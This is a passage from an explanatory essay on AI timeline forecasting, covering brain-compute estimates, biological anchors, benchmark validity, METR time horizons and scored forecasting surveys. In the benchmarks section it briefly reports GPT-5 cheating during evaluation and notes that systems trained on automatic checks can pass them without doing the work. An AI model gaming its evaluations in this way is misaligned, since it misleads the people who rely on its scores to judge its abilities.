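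If better AI then speeds up research further, and that produces still better AI, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR's measurement supports only the starting point of this argument, that progress is roughly twice as fast as before. The argument also assumes that labour and computing power matter equally and that the gains compound. Erdil doubts the compounding, and a forecaster can share that doubt while accepting every point on METR's graph.

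## Was computing power what the 1960s lacked, and is there enough now?

Simon and Minsky's generation worked on computers far slower than today's, and people who defend short timelines often say this is why the early forecasts failed. If they are right, that obstacle is gone, and the early failures are a poor guide to the next few years.

Checking this reply requires an estimate of how much computing human-level intelligence takes, and the brain is the only working example. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate neurons. Another starts with a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit on how much computing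 it could do. Carlsmith found 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is required below 10%.

### The shortfall then and the surplus now

The PDP-10, a standard machine in AI laboratories from the late 1960s, executed about a million instructions a second, according to Moravec's *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). That was a billion times too slow by Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15, and ten million times too slow by the bottom of his plausible range.

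A single chip now reaches the central figure. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format good enough for much AI work (Cottier, *Largest AI Data Center*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the Memphis data centre of that name has the computing power of 1.11 million H100s, or about 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second. That exceeds even the level that Carlsmith thought the brain was unlikely to need.

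| Machine | Operations per second | Compared with 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| PDP-10, late 1960s | 10^6 | One billionth |
| Nvidia V100, about $10,000 in 2020 | 10^14 | One tenth |
| Nvidia H100 | 2 × 10^15 | 2 times |
| Fugaku supercomputer, about $1 billion in 2020 | 4 × 10^17 | 400 times |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 2.2 million times |

The rows are not strictly comparable. A PDP-10 instruction handled a 36-bit number, while the figures for the H100 and Colossus 2 are peak speeds with 8-bit numbers. Real programs rarely reach those peaks. Carlsmith also warns that a machine's speed is useful only if it has enough memory and fast enough access to it. Correcting for all this might change a ratio by a factor of a hundred, which is small compared with an improvement by a factor of about two million billion.

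### Moravec's missing ingredient

In 1976, Hans Moravec, who was working in McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford, argued that AI was held back by a lack of raw computing power. He treated the brain as 40 billion neurons, each switching up to a thousand times a second, and concluded that it was about a million times as powerful as a PDP-10 computer. As a check, he estimated that human vision alone would require 100,000 PDP-10s.

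He compared AI to early attempts at flight. Designing an aircraft around a weak engine is heartbreaking work, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can refine the wings afterwards. With faster computers, researchers could try several crude methods and keep the ones that worked, instead of searching for an efficient method that might not exist.

Moravec recalled that many early AI researchers suspected their machines were much too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and better technology would soon make up the difference. When results stayed sparse, he wrote, the field stopped discussing the problem, partly out of wishful thinking and partly for fear that AI would look impractical and lose its funding. He also blamed snobbery among influential researchers, who wanted to discover the laws of intelligence as physicists do the laws of nature, and looked down on the idea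 that the remaining problems were matters of engineering and scale.

McCarthy replied within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. He also saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would be enough, even on machines a billion times faster. Muehlhauser found that McCarthy told a reporter the following year that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. But McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power.

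His sharpest objection was that a slow computer can run any program that fits in its memory, only more slowly. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 should take 160,000 seconds, just under two days, to fully process one picture, and he had already used several times that much computer time. If Moravec lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision on a single image.

This argument works well for a program that somebody already knows how to write, but much less well for a system that has to learn. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations, which would have taken a PDP-10 with unlimited memory about three billion years. Nobody in 1976 could have waited to find out whether such a system worked. Moravec's case for more computing power was therefore stronger than he realized, since the programs he hoped to run faster were mostly hand-written.

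### Dates taken from hardware

Moravec also expected that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy computing power equivalent to a human brain, which required the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years. The growth rates he published later, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, imply an improvement of only about 64-fold over that decade. AI researchers did not benefit even from that. Moravec wrote that advanced AI and robotics systems had stayed at a million instructions a second for several decades, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect.

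In a 1988 book, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^13 operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010, which is why he forecast humanlike machines by about that year. Supercomputers passed 10^13 early in the 2000s, but no humanlike machine followed. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998) raised the requirement again, to about 10^14, and predicted that cheap machines would meet it in the 2020s. A $10,000 chip did so by 2020. After a poor start, his hardware forecasts became quite accurate, but the intelligence did not arrive with the hardware. His estimate of the computing power it required had also grown a hundredfold since 1976.

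Two later forecasts that relied on the growth of computing have not yet come due. In a 2005 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass a demanding version of Turing's conversation test by 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. If AGI arrives around then, these forecasts will have been close from 24 and 17 years ahead, far better than Simon's or Good's. Until it does, neither counts as a success for forecasting from the growth of computing.

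### What went wrong with biological anchors

The most detailed forecast of this kind is Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on "biological anchors". She asked when somebody could afford to train a system as capable as a human, a much more demanding question than when a computer would match the brain's speed. Her main calculation, as *Biological Anchors* explains it, went roughly like this:

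1. Convert an estimate of the brain's computing into the size of a neural network. This gave about 10^15 adjustable weights, compared with about 10^11 in GPT-3.
2. Use scaling laws from past projects to estimate the cost of training it, which came to 10^30 × H operations. H stands for the "horizon", or how many seconds pass before the system can tell whether an action worked. It is about one second for a slot machine and could be years for founding a company.
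3. Project how fast affordable computing and the efficiency of training methods would grow.
4. Find the date at which the supply meets the requirement.

Cotra repeated the exercise with other anchors, including all the computing done by animal brains during evolution, and took a weighted average. Her median forecast was the early 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared Cotra's inputs with what happened. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. She didn't account for training runs getting longer, which added a little. Her large error was underestimating efficiency gains. She expected better methods to make each operation about 1.3 times as useful every year, but the actual figure was about 3.

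That input was based mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra used a lower figure because researchers had been working directly on a narrow, well-defined problem. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any of the other main ones. Later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be discovered, than on easy ones such as that image test.

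Cotra expected "effective compute", computing power multiplied by efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year, which compounds to about 600-fold in five years. At the actual rate of 10.7-fold a year, it grew about 140,000-fold. In 2023 Davidson extended her model to let AI speed up AI research, and his version gave a median forecast of 2043. When another analyst, John Crox, put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, the median moved to 2030.

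An important input to Cotra's model was wrong, but nobody can yet say that its median was wrong, since AGI has not arrived. Alexander takes some comfort in the fact that correcting one or two numbers gives a date close to those most forecasters now expect. But it is also alarming that one weakly supported number could move the forecast by more than a decade. The original model gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date typically forecast today, largely because it treated uncertain growth rates as known.

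The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the report on different grounds. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that nothing so dramatic has happened. The closest candidate is the 2024 discovery that models improve greatly when they use more computing power on each answer, which he considers too small a change to qualify. Whether it qualifies depends on how large a change Yudkowsky had in mind, but it did add a way of using compute that the report did not track.

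### What speed leaves out

In 2020 Fugaku was already faster than the top of Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, and nobody could make it think like a person. So matching the brain's speed is not enough. Training on a huge scale hasn't been enough so far either. A brain doing 10^15 operations a second for 30 years performs about 10^24 operations. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 according to Epoch AI, which is 500 times as many, and Grok 4 was not AGI. The comparison somewhat favors the brain, because it leaves out the evolution that prepared the brain before those 30 years began.

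The 1960s also lacked methods and data. Language models depend on techniques for training many-layered networks that researchers worked out over decades, and on more digital text than existed before the internet. If Winograd had had a PDP-10 a billion times faster in 1970, SHRDLU would still have been limited to the same 200 words. Faster machines would have helped researchers find better methods sooner, as Moravec argued, but nobody can say how much sooner. Even in the past few years, growth in raw computing accounts for only a little over half of the growth in effective compute, and better methods account for the rest.

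Estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10^13 to 10^21, a factor of a hundred million, but this uncertainty affects forecast dates less when computing is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, an estimate that is a hundred times too low makes a forecast less than three years too early. If growth fell to the 1.4 times a year that better chips alone might provide, the same mistake would make it nearly 14 years too early.

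### How long can compute keep growing?

Construction under way should keep the growth going into 2028, though perhaps more slowly. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Capacity at the sites it tracks is due to rise from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 to 3.7 million at the start of 2028, doubling about every ten months. Developers can exceed the limits of a single site by linking several for one training run.

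Electricity becomes a harder constraint towards 2030. The largest AI data centre by power, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 1,037 megawatts available for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated recent growth and projected that the leading machine in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9,000 megawatts. Such a machine is possible if somebody will pay for it, but it would need nearly nine times the power of today's largest site.

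Chip production sets another limit. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, and that share can't rise above 100%. Total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a laboratory with a tenth of the total (an invented figure) quadrupled its computing every year while the total kept growing at that rate, it would own every AI chip in the world in a little over five years.

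Training runs have also been getting longer, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs may stop getting longer around 2027, because one that takes too long will produce a worse model than one that starts later with better chips and methods. Training compute would then grow about threefold a year instead of fivefold.

Data is the hardest limit to date. If compute grows fivefold each year and developers split the increase evenly between larger models and more text, they need about 2.2 times as much text each year. The requirement would grow from the 20 to 30 trillion tokens in LeCun's calculation to 200 to 300 trillion in under three years, faster than people can write new text. Models can produce some of their own training material by attempting problems and keeping the correct solutions, but this works best where a computer can check the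 answer.

Cotra's formula gives a rough idea of how much a slowdown would matter. If methods became three times as efficient every year after 2020, Grok 4's training in mid-2025 was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 operations using 2020 methods. The table shows when the largest run would reach 10^30 × H if effective compute keeps growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, and if growth in raw compute slows to a factor of 1.4 a year from 2028 while methods keep improving at the same rate.

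| Horizon, H | Growth continues | Raw computing slows in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| One second | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| One day | Early 2031 | Early 2033 |
| One year | Late 2033 | Mid-2037 |

The first row's date has passed without AGI, so either the horizon is longer than a second or the formula underestimates the computing needed. In the other rows, a slowdown delays the date by two to four years. The delay would be longer if the shortage of computing also slowed the search for better methods.

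## Are benchmarks the new toy domains?

Faster computers would not have fixed a forecast that mistook success in the blocks world for a step towards general intelligence. Today's forecasters rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The AI Futures Project has called METR's tasks the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. If benchmarks are toy domains too, fast progress on them may reveal little about when AI will handle ordinary intellectual work.

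SHRDLU's table of blocks was a toy domain for four reasons. It was closed, so nothing from outside could upset the program's plans. It was fully specified, because Winograd had listed every object and every effect of a move. He also built both the world and the program that acted in it, and the program's methods did not carry over to larger worlds.

### Real code, marked by a computer

SWE-bench Verified was long the best-known test of AI programming. It consists of 500 reported bugs from 12 open-source projects. An AI system receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a change to the code. The change passes or fails a set of automated tests.

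These projects are far larger than the blocks world, and people wrote them for their own use. Nobody tells the AI system which parts of the code a change will affect, whereas Winograd gave his program that information about its blocks. Each problem is still closed, though. The system can't ask a colleague what the report means, and it doesn't have to deal with the consequences of its change. The problems are also fairly small. In a sample METR examined, the human fixes altered about 17 lines on average.

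Defining success turned out to be harder than collecting problems. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) recounts OpenAI's argument in February 2026 that leaked problems and badly designed tests had made SWE-bench Verified useless for comparing the best models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaks make scores too high and faulty tests make them too low, so nobody can say how far off a given score is. Scores also depend on the software around the model. When Epoch AI upgraded that software in February and changed the limits on how much text a model could use, results improved significantly.

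Even a fair test can miss much of what makes a code change acceptable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so their decisions were fairly noisy. METR therefore scored models relative to that 68%, so a model whose changes were approved 34% of the time would score 50%.

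Even with this allowance, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or failed to fix the fault. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on AI's ability. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also thinks better instructions would remove many of the problems. Approval rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year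 old.

In October 2026 the programming-tool company Cognition launched a newer benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, to measure what the tests missed. It grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison, so even the strongest models still fail about half the time when the standard is closer to a maintainer's. The problems differ from those in SWE-bench Verified, so this score can't show whether the gap that METR found has narrowed.

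### Who chooses the problems?

Winograd chose problems that he thought his program could solve. Benchmark designers usually work separately from the developers whose models they test, which removes the most obvious bias but leaves a subtler one. METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note that, like most designers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years. This is sensible, because a test that every model fails can't distinguish between them. But it leaves out the tasks furthest from AI's abilities, so rapid success on one benchmark after another is partly a result of how designers choose tasks.

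Developers can also train models for a specific benchmark. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only a few longer tasks and had published a description of each. A company could pay contractors to write similar problems and train on them. The post also notes that many of the tasks of about two or three hours were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, and that OpenAI had openly targeted such skills. This shows that companies had the opportunity, and possibly a motive, to train for METR's tasks specifically, but not that any of them did.

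Models sometimes exploit the way a benchmark is scored. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions that reviewers found many cases of GPT-5 cheating during its evaluation. SHRDLU could not have done this, since it had no score to maximise. A system trained to pass an automatic check may learn to pass it without doing the job, in which case a higher score overstates its ability.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary work?

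In early 2025, a randomised trial by METR suggested that strong benchmark performance did not carry over to real work. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to save time, and afterwards still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. METR later noted that leading models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified on their own.

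METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models appeared to speed developers up. If the earlier models had been another SHRDLU, their successors would have kept improving on tests without becoming more useful to these developers. METR could not say how large the speedup was. Some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk working without it, so the raw results probably understate the benefit. Many developers also ran several AI systems at once, which makes the time spent on one task a poor measure of their output.

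The slowdown in the 2025 trial was evidence about that year's models, and the follow-up suggests that AI became useful at work later than it achieved high test scores. For a forecaster, that delay is a much smaller problem than if high scores had never led to usefulness at work. But the trial also showed that skilled people can misjudge whether AI is helping them, which is a good reason to be wary of the speed-ups that staff at AI companies report.

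OpenAI has published more direct evidence about its own researchers, who delegate work to agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how an AI classifier reads the record of each task, estimates how long a person would have needed, and judges whether the agent succeeded. The company leaves out cases where the outcome is uncertain.

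According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed what they delegated during those months, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks. Researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop".

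Performance varied widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

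Agents now finish a good share of these tasks, which are real work that researchers wanted done. SHRDLU never did anything comparable outside its blocks world. But 46% on jobs of two to four hours is far below what readers might expect from METR's graph, where the models' horizons run to many hours.

### Naam's comparison

The technology writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the shortfall. In November 2026, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons derived from benchmarks with horizons derived from work inside OpenAI and Google. The calculation has four steps:

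1. Take a model that a company's staff use, and look up its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. Convert the score into the 80% time horizon that METR's tasks would be expected to give.
3. Use the company's data on real tasks to estimate the length at which its AI succeeds 80% of the time.
4. Divide the benchmark horizon by the internal one.

The benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam also compared the internal figures with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, and found ratios of 111 and 114. For the best model available on 1 September, the index implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

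As a rough check, the table shows METR's curve fitted to the success rates in The Rundown AI's report. The fit treats every task in a group as having the group's middle length on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
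| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so the very short internal horizon is not an artifact of Naam's method. The table also supports Naam's complaint that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasters predicted. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, with a doubling time of about five months, which is between METR's long-run figure of seven months and its recent estimate of 3.6 months.

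So agents at OpenAI are quickly getting better at completing long tasks some of the time, but only slowly getting better at completing short tasks most of the time. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The curve also has two adjustable numbers and is fitted to only two success rates, so it matches them exactly and no data are left to test the fit.

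Naam responds to the criticism that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. Converting the index to a horizon does add uncertainty, but *AI 2027* gave explicit horizons of its own, and those were even further from the companies' data. Errors in METR's timing of human workers are also too small to explain the gap. Even correcting by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for a large systematic error would leave a ratio of about 14.

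But a ratio of times can exaggerate a difference in ability. OpenAI's internal horizon falls between 2 and 30 minutes, and Fithian found that within this range, longer METR tasks are hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a small improvement in reliability could greatly lengthen the internal horizon.

Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam replies that Anthropic has not published comparable data and calls on it to disclose more. A lead for Anthropic would not affect the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own tasks. It would matter for a forecast of when the first company will reach AGI.

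The remaining criticism, that some real tasks are impossible, is harder to dismiss. People had completed most of METR's tasks before any model tried them. A researcher at OpenAI may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to implement an idea that can't work. Suppose that 15% of requests are impossible (an invented figure). Agents would then have to succeed at 94% of the possible requests to succeed at 80% of all requests. On a METR curve with β at 0.86, a model reaches 80% success on tasks a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, but reaches 94% only on tasks a twenty-fifth as long. The impossible requests alone would make the 80% horizon look five times shorter than it is.

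They would also keep the 80% horizon low while the 50% horizon grew, which is the pattern in the table. But agents that make frequent careless mistakes would produce the same pattern, and the published percentages aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The human times may not be comparable either. METR mostly timed people who were new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers on the same problems in METR's own software. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for a researcher who already knows the system, a 15-minute job at OpenAI could be a two-hour job on METR's scale. Researchers presumably delegate tasks that they expect agents to manage, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction by raising the internal success rate.

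Impossible requests and unfamiliar code could together account for most of Naam's ratio, but nobody has measured either at OpenAI. The ratio's effect on timelines depends mainly on whether it is stable. If benchmarks always overstate horizons by a factor of 33, horizons on real work are about five doublings behind, a delay of 18 months if they double every 3.6 months and just under three years if they double every seven. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam says it has, the delay will grow, and forecasts that extend the benchmark trend will be increasingly too early.

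### Problems nobody built for AI

One can always suspect a benchmark's designers of picking problems of a convenient size. That suspicion can't apply to the three problems AI systems solved in November 2026, which people had posed for their own reasons and failed to solve for decades.

The best known is the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge contributed a lot at the start by guiding the approach, but little by the end, saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Another mathematician, Michael Rubinstein, used his own computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared a few days later.

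OpenAI's result is about multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps to multiply two grids with n rows each, and decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* describes an AI-generated proof that the true value is exactly 9/4. For grids with a million rows, that is roughly 30 trillion steps instead of the school method's billion billion, ignoring constant factors. People had posed the problem and made all the earlier progress, and outside researchers later re-proved the faster method. Many experts had expected the answer to be 2, so the system was not filling in the details of a result they already believed.

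The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs. A start-up called Physical Superintelligence built a research system around an unreleased Anthropic model, and the system found a proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider. People posed the conjecture, built the system and checked the result. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who proposed the conjecture, reported that experts had since read and understood the proof.

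AI has also been finding flaws in widely used software. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, and credited language models for the number, Krebs on Security reported. People still have to confirm and repair what the models find. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

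The mathematics and software problems are unlike a tabletop of blocks. Nobody chose them because a program could handle them, and the knowledge needed to solve them could not have been written down in advance. The same general models also write programs, find security flaws and prove theorems, so their methods carry over between domains. Trying every possible step could not have produced proofs this long, so the models must have learned something about which approaches are promising.

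### What easy checking makes possible

Like benchmark problems, proving theorems and finding security flaws are verifiable tasks, meaning that a computer can check the result quickly and automatically. Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, and an attack on a program either gains access or doesn't. Results in Winograd's blocks world were also easy to check, since anyone could see whether the red block had moved.

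When answers are easy to check, reinforcement learning can reward a model millions of times during training without a person judging each answer. Easy checking also makes an unreliable model useful after training. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of ten. In 44 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If a computer can recognise a correct answer, nobody has to look at the failures, but if only an expert can, somebody may have to read dozens of persuasive wrong answers to find the right one.

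OpenAI's mathematics results show how much checking contributes. On 6 October the company released a large batch of results, with formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI, the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. The mistakes were found within a day because mathematics has exact standards of proof. It can take years to discover that a business plan or school reform was mistaken, and by then other causes have usually made the evidence harder to interpret.

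Marcus goes further in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that much of the recent advance comes from tools such as code interpreters and automatic verification, and that these techniques probably work best in areas like programming. If so, success in mathematics gives little reason to expect equally fast progress in management or teaching. Models' weaker results on METR's judgement tasks are consistent with this.

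Easy checking doesn't explain everything, though. Inference code is easier to test than most kinds of work, yet OpenAI's agents failed at it three times out of four. In its January note, METR reported that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models had poor vision, even though a computer can often check whether such a task has succeeded. A check at the end also doesn't show how to reach a solution. Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads anywhere useful. In the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, an AI system successfully worked through about three days of such steps, so models can already exercise some judgement between checks.

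The most important case for short timelines is AI research itself, which is only partly verifiable. A researcher can quickly measure whether a change to the training method reduces a small model's error, but may need months and a very expensive training run to learn whether a new research direction was worth choosing. In interviews, OpenAI staff credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's programming agent, had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If agents also learn to choose good research directions, their dependence on quick checks will look temporary. If they don't, forecasts based on verifiable tasks will have repeated the old error in a new form, by treating problems that are easy to mark as representative of intellectual work.

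## In which direction have recent AI forecasts been wrong?

Simon and Newell were wrong about chess as well as general intelligence, and McCarthy lost his bet on chess programs. If today's forecasters are repeating the mistake, their short-term predictions should also come true late or not at all. Many of those predictions can now be checked. Most of the ones about test scores were too cautious, while several about workplaces, roads and politics were too bold.

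### Tournaments and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament in which 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and the others were experts in one of the subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. AI systems had just reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Language models also did better than expected on three benchmarks, in competition mathematics, exam questions and reading comprehension. On average, superforecasters had given these four results a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%.

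The superforecasters' probabilities for the four results multiply to about 1 in 32,000, but that would be the chance of all four only if they were independent. Better language models contributed to all four, so they were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

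An earlier contest had more mixed results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus, with cash prizes. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Across all these questions, the true values were spread evenly over the range that forecasters had considered possible, as they should be if the forecasters were unbiased. However, benchmark scores tended to land high in that range, while computing power and the number of research papers tended to land low. Some of the low group had little to do with AI progress, such as a measure of computing power that covered supercomputers used mostly for scientific simulations.

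AI researchers' forecasts have been less accurate since 2016, though one popular comparison exaggerates the decline. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander scored two surveys that asked researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Of the milestones that could be judged from the 2016 survey, six came earlier than forecast and six came later. From the 2022 survey, nine came early and none late. But Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest date forecast in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet.

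The early results are harder to explain away, because researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Well-judged forecasts would produce only about three such surprises in 32. Some of these milestones had already been reached before the 2022 survey. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but respondents expected that in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more three months after the survey closed, though researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. The typical predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart.

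Researchers also misjudged which tasks were hard, as Mitchell's second fallacy would suggest. The 2016 group thought AI would fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, but Erdil still places human-speed laundry folding in 2027. The group also thought AI would not prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals until 2066, and it did so about forty years earlier.

A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers was no more accurate on mathematics. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd counts an OpenAI solution from September 2026 as meeting that description, and Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had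 predicted something similar in July 2025, and Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Two of Todd's formal forecasts also greatly underestimated AI progress, although Todd had argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were bolder than most people's. For three other forecasts, results have stayed within the ranges Todd gave. One of these, a six-hour 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, looks about right, and another, for AI companies' revenue, may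 prove too high.

Todd gives two reasons why some forecasts underestimated progress. AI progress had sped up since 2024, but it wasn't clear whether that would last, so Todd set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also read low scores too literally. A rise from 2% to 4% is only two points, but it doubles the score, and three more doublings would bring it to 32%.

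By March 2026, Cotra thought her January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was much too low. She had given only a 20% chance that the figure would exceed about 40 hours. The forecast doesn't fall due until the end of December.

People who already expected AGI soon made better forecasts. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited by the website AI Digest, forecast the values of several measures at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

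| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
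| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

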